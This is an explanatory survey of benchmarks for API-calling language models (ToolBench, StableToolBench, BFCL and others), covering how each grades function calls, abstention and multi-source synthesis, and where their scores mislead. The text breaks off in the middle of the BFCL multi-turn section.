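# Benchmarks for API-calling language models: what ToolBench, BFCL and τ-bench measure and what they miss

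## What a function call is and what a test of one has to check

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot look up today's weather, read a shop's order records or send an email. Function calling, or tool calling, makes such tasks possible. The model writes a structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments, other software runs the function, and the result comes back to the model as text. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model and that the model uses by generating calls. Some tools gather information, some change something (a calendar, a bank balance), some just compute, and many do more than one of these.

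Since 2023 researchers have published many benchmarks for function calling. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for grading what the model does with them. Some benchmarks give a call-level score, which measures whether the model called the right functions with the right arguments in the right order. Others give a task-level score, which measures whether the user got what they asked for, whatever calls the model made. People who choose a model by its score usually care about the task, so it matters how well call-level scores indicate task success.

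### One exchange from start to finish

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, a user asks what the weather is like in Paris today. The version here combines the guide's sample result with its fuller description of the function. The developer's application sends the model the question and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of a function: its name, purpose, arguments and their types. The function here is `get_weather`, and it takes two arguments.

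| Argument | Type | What it accepts | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `location` | text | a city and country | yes |
| `units` | text, from a fixed list | `celsius` or `fahrenheit` | yes |

The model does not answer the user yet. It writes a call, which in shorthand looks like this:

`get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")`

The application runs the function (the model never does) and gets back a temperature of 25 and the unit C. It then sends the question, the call and the result to the model in a second request, and the model replies that it is 25°C in Paris today. If the task had needed another call, the model could have written one instead of replying, and the application would have repeated these steps.

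Even in this simple example, more than one call could be correct. The user didn't specify units. Celsius is a sensible guess for Paris, but an American tourist might want Fahrenheit. Similarly, "Paris" would probably have worked as well as "Paris, France". Whoever writes the answer key (the reference calls, end state or text that a benchmark grades against) has to decide which variants to accept.

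### Six places where it can go wrong

The model in the example was given only one function, so it did not have to search for it. Real collections can contain thousands. Tool retrieval means finding candidate functions in a collection too large to show the model at once. OpenAI suggests that developers start a turn with fewer than 20 functions, and offers a search tool that its newer models can use to load others as needed. Retrieval can be the main source of errors. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made models search for a function before calling it, and failed searches accounted for 68% of GPT-4's errors.

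Once the model has the candidate functions, it has to choose among them. A `get_forecast` function might sit beside `get_weather`, with a description that differs by a few words. A model can also call a function that does not exist, which was common in 2023.

The model then has to fill in the arguments. Li and colleagues list some typical mistakes: a company name where the function needs a stock code, a date in the wrong format, a placeholder where a value should be. Developers can now prevent some of these. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes the model's calls follow the schema, which should rule out a missing argument or a number in place of text. It doesn't prevent errors of meaning, such as "Paris, Texas" when the user meant "Paris, France", because both satisfy the schema. These errors are also harder to grade.

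When one user message needs several calls, the task is multi-step, and a test also has to consider the order of the calls. A multi-turn task, by contrast, has several user messages. Suppose the user wants the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá emailed to Bob. The model can look up the temperatures in either order or at the same time, but it needs both before it can send the email. An answer key that lists only the sequence starting with Paris would fail a model that starts with Bogotá. Some tasks have no fixed number of calls. Wang and colleagues give the example of a ticket purchase that the model repeats until it succeeds.

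A model should sometimes make no call, because no available function fits or because the user has left out something necessary. Correctly holding back in these cases is called abstention. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that earlier tests checked only whether the model made a call, and ignored what it did instead. Its benchmark uses questions that nobody could answer without a tool and offers four behaviours: answer directly (which here always means making something up), call a tool, ask the user for the missing detail, or say that the available tools cannot do it. xLAM 7B, a small model specialised in function calling, held back correctly on 79.8% of the irrelevant-tool questions in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the best result in the comparison. On When2Call it chose the right behaviour 42.7% of the time, the worst result. Part of that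 gap is probably due to difficulty, since When2Call's mismatches are deliberately close, such as a request for grades when the only tool holds student records. Still, a model can evidently learn when not to call a function without learning how to respond instead.

The last step at which a model can fail is using the results of its calls. It can report 25°C as 25°F, swap the two cities, or reply confidently when a call has returned an error. This step is close to copying when there is only one lookup, but it may be most of the task when several results overlap or disagree. Researchers call the harder case multi-source synthesis, which means combining, comparing and reconciling results from several sources to reach an answer that no single source contains.

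### Four ways to grade

AST matching grades a call without running it. A program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST) and compares its parts with the accepted values. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model loads DenseNet-121, an image classifier, from an online collection. The grader checks the loading function, the name of the collection and the name of the classifier. It skips another argument, `pretrained=True`, because that argument is optional in Python. This rule is reasonable, but `pretrained=True` loads the trained weights, so a call without it can pass and still give the user an untrained network. AST matching cannot detect whether a call would do its job when run, or anything that happens after it.

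Grading by execution runs the call and checks the outcome. API-Bank counts a call as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result, so a call that spells "Paris" differently can still pass. This method requires working functions whose results don't change over time. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the results of search queries once and replayed them in later tests. Grading by execution can still pass a wrong call that happens to return the same result as the right one, and it also doesn't check the model's reply.

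A state check compares the state of the database or simulated system after the run with the correct state, so any sequence of calls that produces that state passes. It doesn't test anything that leaves the state unchanged, which includes all lookups and whatever the model tells the user. The Paris exchange changes no database, so a state check would pass a model that did nothing.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the answer, or the record of the whole run, as a success or failure. It can grade free text, where many different answers may be correct. It cannot detect an error that neither the text it is given nor its reference answer reveals, and Ross and colleagues note that scores can change with the choice of judge.

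### The first benchmarks

API-Bank appeared in April 2023, a month before Gorilla. Li and colleagues interviewed about 500 users about what they wanted from API-calling models, then built 73 working functions and had annotators write 314 dialogues containing 753 calls. The tasks come at three levels: call a known function; search for a function and call it; plan, search and call several in a row. GPT-4 got 63.7% of calls right at the lowest level, 37.0% at the middle one and 70.0% at the highest. That order is odd, but the upper two levels had only 50 dialogues each, too few to rely on it. API-Bank graded the models' replies with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's text. At the lowest level, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on correct calls (63.7% to 59.4%) but scored lower on replies (0.37 to 0.46). Either GPT-3.5 made better use of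 what the calls returned, or overlap in wording is a poor measure of a good reply. The second seems more likely, but we can't tell from these scores.

Patil and colleagues built a broad dataset, APIBench, which covers 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public collections. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and each task requires exactly one call. The researchers chose AST matching because more than 40 models could serve a request to classify an image, and running the code would not show whether the model under test had picked a suitable one. They also counted invented functions separately from wrong choices among real ones. On the TensorFlow Hub collection, GPT-4 got 18.2% of calls right and made up 78.7%, while Gorilla, a much smaller model trained on data like APIBench's, got 83.8% right. The models saw no documentation in this setting, so these figures measure memory for function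 names at least as much as skill in calling. A model that receives a schema, as in the Paris exchange, does not have to recall the names.

Both benchmarks mainly tested function calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has since moved from checking that calls are correct to checking that whole tasks succeed in interactive settings.

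### The claim

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions designed to require several sources. It states that evaluation in existing benchmarks centred on APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program uses another) "typically centers on single-tool correctness rather than multi-source synthesis". The statement refers to four benchmarks: ToolBench, which draws on thousands of live web services; the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) extended from single calls to longer agentic tasks; τ-bench, which simulates customer service; and ACEBench, a newer test of tool use. The conference version (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence unchanged.

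The claim appears in a review of related work, has no measurement behind it, and comes from people with a new benchmark to motivate. It may still be right, but it combines two assertions, that these benchmarks grade single tools and that they do not grade synthesis. The second can be true of a benchmark even if the first is not. For example, a state check on a finished booking grades much more than one tool, but the booking may never have required the model to weigh one source against another. Elsewhere in the same paper, Du and colleagues drop the "typically" and describe τ-bench as a test of isolated tool calls.

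The claim changes little for filling in arguments. It includes the concession that existing benchmarks cover this, and whether an argument is correct doesn't depend on how many sources the task involves. In a longer task, though, the model may have to take the value from an earlier result.

Du and colleagues credit the API benchmarks with testing whether a model can discover and select functions. If the rest of their account is right, those tests reward finding one tool that serves the request. When a question needs several sources, the model also has to recognize that the first tool to return something plausible is not enough, and look for a second that could contradict it. A model could be excellent at finding one suitable tool without ever attempting this further search.

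The first assertion is most open to challenge on ordering, because any benchmark that grades a chain of calls already tests more than a single tool. However, a chain of calls doesn't always require synthesis. For example, a model that looks up a customer's number and passes it to a refund function must make two calls in the right order, but it has nothing to reconcile.

If the claim is right, the tests cover only the easier half of deciding when to abstain. They check whether a function fits the request and whether the user has supplied enough detail. Someone working from several sources must also judge whether the evidence they gather supports any answer.

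The claim matters most for how a model uses the results of its calls, since that is where synthesis happens. If grading ends at the call, a model that retrieves three correct figures and draws the wrong conclusion from them gets full marks. If grading covers the outcome but the tasks only ever need one figure, the model deserves its full marks, but the score doesn't show whether it can combine several. We should therefore check whether each benchmark can fail a run in which every call is right but the model misuses the results, and whether its tasks give the model a real opportunity to fail that way.

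## ToolBench: thousands of live web APIs and a model as judge

Du, Zhang and colleagues list ToolBench among the benchmarks that typically grade single tools. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built it for *ToolLLM*, mostly as training data to teach open models to use web services, and kept 1,100 tasks for testing. This section covers that benchmark, not the much smaller ToolBench of eight tasks that Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) had released two months earlier in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*.

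### From a marketplace to a set of tasks

The functions come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish web services. In ToolBench, an "API" is one function, and a "tool" is a bundle of APIs from one provider. A database tool might have one API for reading and another for writing. Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs and dropped those that did not work, responded too slowly or returned unusable output such as error pages. That left 16,464 APIs from 3,451 tools in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather.

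ChatGPT wrote the tasks to fit APIs that had already been chosen. The researchers sampled a few APIs, showed ChatGPT their documentation and three hand-written examples, and asked for ten requests that a user might make of those APIs, with a list of the relevant APIs for each request. They threw out any request whose list included an API from outside the sample.

The tasks fall into three groups, according to how the researchers sampled the APIs:

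| Group | Where the APIs come from | Requests generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I1 | one tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | two to five tools in the same category | 84,815 |
| I3 | two to five tools in the same collection | 25,251 |

A RapidAPI collection groups tools by a shared purpose or feature. Collections are finer than categories and can cut across them. Qin and colleagues chose tools from the same category or collection because tools picked at random rarely fit into one natural request.

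Each request in I1, the simplest group, involves only one tool. ChatGPT was instructed to write requests that use two to five APIs and to avoid any that a single API call could serve. If it followed those instructions, even I1 consists of multi-step tasks.

### Backing out of a bad call

The usual way to run a model on such tasks in 2023 was ReACT, in which the model alternates between a short written thought and a call until it answers. One bad call can trap it in a loop, so Qin and colleagues proposed a depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT). If a call to a weather API returns an error, for example, the model can abandon that branch. The system then returns it to an earlier point in the run, shows it what it has already tried there and prompts it to try something different. The search is depth-first because it follows one branch to its end before starting another, and it needs to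 find only one working chain of calls. If the model never abandons a branch, DFSDT is identical to ReACT.

In a preliminary test, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of tasks with ReACT and 63.8% with DFSDT. Extra attempts explain only part of the gap. When the researchers let ReACT start over until it had cost as much as DFSDT, it passed 44.5% of tasks.

A DFSDT score therefore measures a model together with a search procedure. The search also suits lookups better than actions, because returning to an earlier point in the run does not undo an action such as sending an email.

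### When a refusal counts as a pass

Qin and colleagues wrote no reference solutions for the test tasks because the answers from live services change and many different chains of calls can serve the same request. Their grader, ToolEval, produces two scores using an LLM judge (ChatGPT) that votes at least four times on each run.

The pass rate is a task-level score, the share of runs that the judge accepts. The published rules depend on whether the request was solvable with the APIs provided:

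| Situation | The model answers | The model refuses or gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvable, and the APIs returned useful information | pass only if the answer completely resolves the request | fail |
| Solvable, but the APIs returned nothing useful | pass if it resolves the request, or if the model had tried every API | pass if the model had tried every API |
| Unsolvable | pass if it resolves the request anyway, fail if it is made up | pass |

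These rules are a sensible way to treat abstention on services that often break, but the pass rate then counts excused failures along with finished tasks.

The win rate is how often the judge prefers a model's run to a reference run of the same task by ChatGPT with ReACT. The judge's criteria include how much of the needed information the answer contains, whether the answer accurately describes what the model did, and how many potentially useful APIs the model tried (more is better).

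With DFSDT, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 71.1% and a win rate of 70.4%. ToolLLaMA, a small open model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench, got 66.7% and 60.0%, close to ChatGPT's 64.8% and 64.3%.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass decisions and 80.3% of comparisons. Qin and colleagues add that human experts often disagreed with each other about which run was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs, while others preferred one that tried everything to cross-check the information.

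Later checks of the same kind of judge mostly found lower agreement with people. *AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 73.9% of a sample of answers, and GPT-4 on 96.5%. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found 68% agreement for GPT-3.5 and 74% for GPT-4 Turbo on 50 answers. On 50 comparisons between runs, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance. The samples are small and differ from one another, so I would not put much weight on any one figure, but together they suggest that 87.1% is optimistic.

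A bigger problem lay in how the pass rate treated unsolvable tasks. Du, Wei and Zhang describe the calculation as

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

so that every task the judge called unsolvable was a pass. (This is cruder than the published rules, under which a made-up answer should fail, but Guo and colleagues describe it the same way.) A system that fetches useless APIs makes its tasks look unsolvable, and the formula rewards it for this. When Du, Wei and Zhang picked the APIs at random, the pass rate was 99.0%.

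Guo and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary runs. They ran GPT-3.5 three times each with a single chain of calls and with DFSDT, on the same 200 tasks from I1:

| Method | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single chain | 23, 29, 40 | 19, 16, 20 | 33.0%, 31.5%, 37.5% |
| DFSDT | 68, 59, 54 | 17, 20, 22 | 50.5%, 46.5%, 55.0% |

DFSDT solved hardly any more tasks than a single chain. Its pass rate was higher because the judge labeled more of its tasks unsolvable, even though both methods had the same tasks. Much of its original advantage may therefore have come from the pass-rate formula, although it did better than a single chain in some later tests with better grading.

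Du, Wei and Zhang replaced the formula with the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to solve the request. They also checked the test tasks and kept the 632 that some API in the collection could serve. ToolLLaMA with its own retriever got 22.9% on these, compared with 67.3% in the original paper. Dropping the unsolvable tasks made little difference, since the same system got 20.4% on the full set. The rest of the drop must come from the new measure, the stricter judge and any services that had broken in the meantime, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

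### Finding the functions

Sixteen thousand schemas do not fit into a prompt, so retrieving the right tools is part of the problem. Qin and colleagues trained a retriever that turns the request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers, then returns the APIs whose numbers are closest to the request's. They measured it with NDCG@5, which is 100 when the relevant APIs fill the top of the first five results. Their retriever averaged 84.9, compared with 45.4 for an OpenAI embedding model not trained on ToolBench and 17.0 for BM25, a standard keyword search.

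The answer key for this test is the list of APIs that ChatGPT named when it wrote the request. RapidAPI has many services that do nearly the same thing, so a retriever can lose points for finding a good alternative.

Most of the published pass rates do not involve retrieval, because the researchers gave each model the APIs from the answer key. In the one exception, ToolLLaMA chose from the five APIs its retriever ranked highest and scored slightly better than with the answer key's APIs (67.3% to 66.7%). Qin and colleagues concluded that the retriever had found more suitable APIs. They may be right, but under the original formula less suitable APIs could also have raised the score. Using the revised formula, Du, Wei and Zhang got a lower score with retrieved APIs (22.9%) than with the answer key's (25.6%). The gap was wider when GPT-4 made the calls (31.8% to 38.9%).

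AnyTool, the system Du, Wei and Zhang proposed, divides the search among GPT-4 agents. One picks categories, others pick tools within them, and others pick APIs within those tools. If the attempt fails, the search starts again with the reason for the failure. AnyTool solved 58.2% of the filtered tasks, far more than GPT-4 did even with the answer key's APIs. Part of this gain is probably real, because a second search can recover from a bad first one. However, GPT-4 both decides within the system whether to retry and does the final grading, so retrying until it accepts an answer should also favor answers that the final grader will accept. On one I2 subset, the score fell from 58.9% to 19.6% without the retries.

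### Several tools, but little to combine

ToolBench's I2 and I3 instructions require several tools, which seems to contradict the claim that the benchmark is about single-tool correctness. The judge also grades the whole run, including the answer, so the claim is wrong if it means that ToolBench checks one call at a time.

ToolBench only partly tests synthesis. A run can fail even when every call is right, because an answer that ignores half the request does not completely resolve it. But the judge has no reference answer, and the pass rules don't require it to check the figures in the answer against what the APIs returned, or to check a conclusion that draws on several of them. A wrong conclusion therefore fails only if the judge happens to detect it. The win rate's factuality criterion doesn't fill this gap, because it covers whether the model accurately describes what it did and what failed.

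The tasks rarely seem to require such a conclusion. Qin and colleagues gave ChatGPT an example of a multi-tool request to imitate, in which a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw it a birthday party, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. This takes three tools, but the answer is just the three results listed together. Another example asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport and for the chemical elements associated with exercise. A good answer might link the two, but an answer could pass without doing so.

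The closest thing to synthesis is in the instructions for single-tool requests, where a user wants today's weather, the frequency of rain in Ohio in September and news about climate change, to help them understand whether the climate will change soon. Answering requires a judgement from several pieces of fairly weak evidence. But no one recorded the right judgement, so the judge can only assess whether the answer looks complete.

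Random sampling explains much of this. People usually turn to two sources because of something they want to know, but ChatGPT was given a handful of APIs and had to invent a reason to use them together. The number of tools in a ToolBench task is therefore a poor guide to how much the task requires combining them.

### What happened when the APIs changed

A benchmark on live services depends on their developers keeping them running. In early 2024 Guo and colleagues repeated four of the published runs on the I1 tasks with unseen instructions:

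| Method | Pass rate reported in 2023 | Pass rate when re-run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, single chain | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, DFSDT | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single chain | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0% | 34.0% |

All four fell, but I think this is weaker evidence of decaying APIs than it looks. Three identical runs of GPT-3.5 with DFSDT had varied by 8.5 percentage points, so a fall of 1.3 points could easily be noise, as could part of the 6.3-point fall for the single chain. ToolLLaMA fell much further. However, in September 2024 the benchmark's code repository, *StableToolBench* (THUNLP-MT, 2024), reported problems in the code used to run ToolLLaMA. Fixing these raised ToolLLaMA's average on the new benchmark from 33.9% to 48.2% with a single chain, and from 46.6% to 54.6% with DFSDT. The same problems probably lowered its scores in the re-run.

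Guo and colleagues also tested the APIs directly by having GPT-4 Turbo write a call for each one, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of all the APIs failed because of parsing errors in the benchmark's local copy of the documentation, which the researchers later fixed. Another 30% or so failed for reasons that seem to lie with the service itself, such as no connection, a nonexistent address, changed parameters or refused access. A few of these failures may have been bad calls by GPT-4 Turbo, but if anything like 30% of the APIs do not work, scores can't be compared from one year to the next. When Guo and colleagues deliberately switched off some of the working tools, scores dropped considerably.

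### A simulated marketplace

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tasks and replaces the live services with a virtual server. When a model makes a call, the server first checks a cache for a response to exactly the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a response from the API's documentation and up to five real calls to it. The server saves whatever comes back, so the next model to make that call gets the same result.

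By February 2024 the cache held about 165,000 responses. It covered around 97% of calls by the older GPT models, whose previous runs had helped to fill it, and between 76% and 91% of calls by newer ones.

Guo and colleagues also changed the grading. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on whether each task was solvable, which left 765 of the 1,100 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each answer, and the solvable pass rate scores it 1 if solved, 0.5 if the verdict is unsure and 0 if unsolved. (The paper swaps the last two values, presumably by mistake.) A model can no longer gain from tasks that look impossible, but the three voting models matched the human labels only 71% to 82% of the time on a labelled sample.

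The virtual server kept scores stable, as intended. GPT-4 with DFSDT scored 69.7% with all the working tools on and 69.9% with half of them off. The design almost guarantees this, because calls to a broken tool go to the simulator. The judge was still a source of instability. GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT initially led GPT-3.5 by 73.2% to 68.1%. The maintainers then switched to a newer version of the judge, and THUNLP-MT now lists the February 2024 runs at 60.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 63.0% for GPT-3.5.

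OpenAI could also change the GPT-4 Turbo simulator at any time. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced it with MirrorAPI, an open model with 7 billion parameters that they trained to imitate the APIs. They called working RapidAPI services, filtered the responses and added some synthetic examples, which gave them 95,272 training pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 APIs. For about 44,000 of these pairs, a reasoning model also wrote an explanation of how the API seemed to work.

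It imitates the APIs in its training data quite closely. Its responses to new requests to those APIs scored between 74 and 86 against the real responses on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. On successful calls to APIs outside its training data, it scored 35.6, while GPT-4o, which had only the documentation, scored 13.4.

The more useful test compared whole runs. The researchers generated new requests, kept 158 for which every API worked, and ran the same models on the real services, on MirrorAPI and on a simulation by GPT-4o. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, but scores with GPT-4o were much lower, so the choice of simulator can change a model's score.

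### What the simulation leaves out

Simulation makes the benchmark repeatable again and thousands of dead functions usable, but the results no longer have to be true. Guo and colleagues say that if a user asks for today's weather, the simulator should produce a reasonable temperature, which doesn't need to be the real one. In their test, human annotators could not reliably tell simulated responses from real ones and tended to find the simulated ones more realistic, but this only shows that the responses look right.

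That is good enough for checking whether a model can choose a function and fill in its arguments. It is much less suitable for testing whether the model can synthesize results from several APIs, because each simulator generates its response from one request and one API's documentation (plus, in the 2024 version, earlier calls to that API), without the results other APIs have returned in the same run. Suppose a model asks two weather services about Paris and gets 25°C from one and 14°C from the other. On live services it could look for the reason, such as a different hour or an old reading, but if both numbers are invented there may be no reason to find. Similarly, if a model adds a meeting to a calendar and then asks for the list of meetings, nothing ensures that the new one is there.

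The simulators also fail less often than real APIs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not reproduce connection failures, which a working agent has to handle. This probably affects DFSDT most, since it was designed largely to back out of failed calls. With a version of MirrorAPI tuned on StableToolBench's cache, GPT-4o passed 32.0% of the solvable tasks with a single chain and 30.9% with DFSDT.

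The 2025 paper also introduced a score called final answer completeness. It comes from a small model that is trained to imitate the verdicts of larger judges and is given only the request and the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that users care about the answer, not how the model reached it, which is a fair reason to leave the calls out of the grading. However, the instructions for the verdicts are to assume the information is accurate unless a severe error conflicts with common knowledge, and not to be too harsh, so a wrong conclusion from correct results will usually pass. GPT-4o with DFSDT got 45.3% even on this lenient measure, so many of its answers must have left out part of the request or declined it.

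The table shows how much a 2023 model's score can vary. All the runs used DFSDT, and the last row comes from re-grading recordings that the ToolBench team had released.

| Source of the score | Tasks | APIs | Judge | GPT-4 | ToolLLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues (2023) | 1,100 | live | ChatGPT | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) | 632 | live | GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.6% |
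| Guo and colleagues (2024), with the later correction for ToolLLaMA | 765 | cached and simulated | GPT-4 Turbo | 58.5% | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | 765 | live (2023 recordings) | GPT-4o | 18.5% | 8.2% |

The last row casts the most doubt on the original scores, because the researchers did not run the models again. They attribute the drop mainly to a stricter judge, and note that the recordings contain many failing tools, a kind of failure the original rules could excuse. On I3, the group with the widest mix of tools, GPT-4's score fell from 71.0% to 2.2%. This could reflect a failure to combine tools, but a request that needs several tools is also more likely to include a broken one, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

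### ToolBench in 2026

Newer models have long since replaced the ones scored above, but the tasks are still in use. *ToolGate* (January 2026) reports ToolEval's pass rate and win rate alongside results on a newer benchmark of MCP servers. Its win rate uses a recent open model, Qwen-3 235B, as the opponent. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (February 2026) uses the 765 solvable tasks and still compares its runs with GPT-3.5. *ParaTool* (May 2026) pairs StableToolBench with BFCL. A reader who sees "ToolBench" in a recent results table therefore has to check which tasks, server and judge were used and, for a win rate, which opponent.

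*From Relevance to Validity* (October 2026) applies a stricter filter to 5,000 candidate requests from ToolBench. It first keeps the 3,078 whose annotated function is in its library. Requiring a public read-only API leaves 1,528, and requiring arguments that can be filled in from the schema leaves 745. Of these, 354 have a valid response from the simulator tuned on the cache. Removing everything that needs a login, changes data or has live side effects leaves 147.

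## BFCL: from matching one call to web search and memory

ToolBench became hard to repeat because its functions were other people's live services. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly avoided this problem at first by using AST matching instead of running the functions. Patil and colleagues note in their paper on the leaderboard that this method scales easily to thousands of functions. Later versions added conversations with simulated services, then web search and memory, and also scored some of what happens after the call.

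Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the software page of the Berkeley project behind the Gorilla model, lists what each version added:

| Version | Additions | Main way of grading them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 (2024) | single-turn tests written by the team | AST matching |
| V2 (2024) | single-turn tests contributed by users | AST matching |
| V3 (2024) | conversations with simulated services | state and results after each turn |
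| V4 (July 2025) | web search, memory, format sensitivity | final answer, for search and memory |

The older tests stayed in the benchmark, so a "BFCL score" can mean quite different things depending on the version. Liu and Han (2026) report in *Asking Earns Nothing* that BFCL is one of the leaderboards developers cite most when they release a model. Its grading rules therefore have some influence over what developers train for.

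### Matching one call

The original single-turn tests differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls the request needs. *CaveAgent* (2026) gives the size of each category, not counting some extra simple tests in Java and JavaScript:

| Category | Functions offered | Calls needed | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | one | one | 400 |
| Multiple | several | one | 200 |
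| Parallel | one | several | 200 |
| Parallel-multiple | several | several | 200 |

In a parallel test reproduced by Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, a user asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The model has one function and should call it three times. The first call could be:

`calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount=30.45, city="Chicago", state="Illinois")`

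For each argument, the answer key holds a list of accepted values. A key that allows for abbreviations would look like this:

| Argument | Type | Accepted values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `purchase_amount` | number | 30.45 |
| `city` | text | "Chicago", "CHI" |
| `state` | text | "Illinois", "IL" |

The matcher parses the call and checks its parts in turn:

1. The function name must be `calculate_sales_tax`.
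2. Every required argument must be present, and the call can't include an argument that the function doesn't have.
3. Each value must have the right type. An amount in quotation marks is text, so it fails here.
4. Each value must equal one of the accepted values for its argument. Capital letters make no difference in text, but the items of a list must be in the same order as in the key.

The matcher then does the same for the other two cities. The three calls can come in any order, but grading is all-or-nothing, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes. A model that gets two cities right and misspells the third scores the same as one that makes no call.

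The parallel categories also require the model to write all the calls at once. *CaveAgent* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53.1% on the 1,000 tests in the table, and attributes this to a strong tendency to make one call at a time. This explanation fits, because if every test counts equally, a model that failed all the tests needing several calls could score at most 60%. When the same model wrote Python code instead of structured calls, it scored 94.0%. For a user who wants three tax figures, making the calls one after another would have given the same result, but more slowly.

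V1 also ran some calls and checked what they returned. The 22 V4 categories listed in *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark with the EvalScope toolkit, include none of these tests.

### Correct calls that fail and useless calls that pass

Agarwal and colleagues searched outputs from five datasets for correct calls that BFCL's matcher rejects. In one case, a model searched for mystery books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery". The answer key had the same keywords in the opposite order, so the call failed. In another, a model's call to get the top 50 players of a game left out the page number. The schema's default was 0, the same value as in the answer key, but the matcher reported a missing argument.

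These problems are fairly small on BFCL's own tests. Agarwal and colleagues graded 2,351 single-turn answers from GPT-5.3-chat with BFCL's matcher and with a more lenient one they wrote. BFCL's matcher rejected 67 calls that theirs accepted and accepted 6 that theirs rejected, so the model scored 84.1% with BFCL's matcher and 86.7% with theirs. Some of the 67 may be real errors, because the lenient matcher accepts longer text values if a small language model rates them as similar enough. BFCL's matcher did much worse on datasets with keys in a different style. On one large dataset, it accepted 44% of the calls, while the lenient matcher accepted 88%.

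The matcher can also accept a wrong call. Suppose a user asks for restaurants within 5 kilometres, and the function takes a distance and a unit. A test author might accept 5 or 5000 for the distance and "km" or "m" for the unit. But the matcher checks each argument separately, so it would also accept 5 with "m", which limits the search to five metres. The author can prevent this by accepting only one unit, but then the matcher rejects a correct call that uses the other.

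Du and colleagues describe BFCL as a test of single-tool correctness. This is about right for the single-turn tests, because AST matching ignores everything after the call. A parallel-multiple test can involve several tools, but no call depends on another's result, and the model never has to combine the results.

### User-contributed functions and abstention

V2 added functions and requests contributed by companies, open-source developers and other users. BFCL calls these tests "live" because of where the requests came from. The name is confusing, since the functions still don't run and the matcher grades the calls as before. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes the live tests as measuring, among other things, how models cope with ambiguous requests.

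LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party record of the leaderboard, includes the sub-scores of twelve models from the board dated 12 April 2026. All twelve scored lower on the live tests than on the team's own tests, by between 2 and 12 percentage points. This could be because real requests are messier, or because ambiguous requests have more reasonable answers than the answer key lists. We can't tell from the scores alone which matters more.

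BFCL tests abstention with "irrelevance" items, in which none of the available functions fits the request. The model passes if it makes no call, whatever it says instead. When2Call was built to evaluate what the model says in those cases.

The irrelevance score also rewards models that make few calls, since a model that never made any would get 100%. Among the twelve models, GPT-5-nano had the highest irrelevance score (89.1%) and the lowest scores on both the live tests (59.4%) and the team's own tests (68.0%). Part of its irrelevance score may therefore come from a general tendency to make few calls, or from calls too malformed to count. The overall score limits how much a model can gain this way, because a model that never called a function would score badly on every other part. BFCL also has "relevance" items, in which at least one function fits, but there are only about 16 and they don't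 count towards the overall score.

### Conversations with simulated services

V3 moved from single requests to conversations. The model works with eight simulated services: a file system, a trading account, travel booking, a vehicle, messaging, a social network, a ticket system and a calculator. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code that grades these conversations and counted 128 functions. The 200 base conversations average just under four user messages and six reference calls each, so the tests are multi-turn and multi-step.

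In one scenario that Liu and Han describe, the user asks the model to convert a number of gallons to litres, then add 20 gallons of fuel to the car. Next the user asks it to start the engine, which takes four calls, one each for the parking brake, the door locks, the brake pedal and the ignition. Finally, the model should check the tyre pressure and find the nearest repair shop if the pressure is below 33.

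The grader keeps two copies of the simulated services. It runs the model's calls on one and the reference calls on the other, and compares them after each user message. To pass the turn, the model must satisfy two conditions:

- Its copy of the services must be in the same state as the reference copy.
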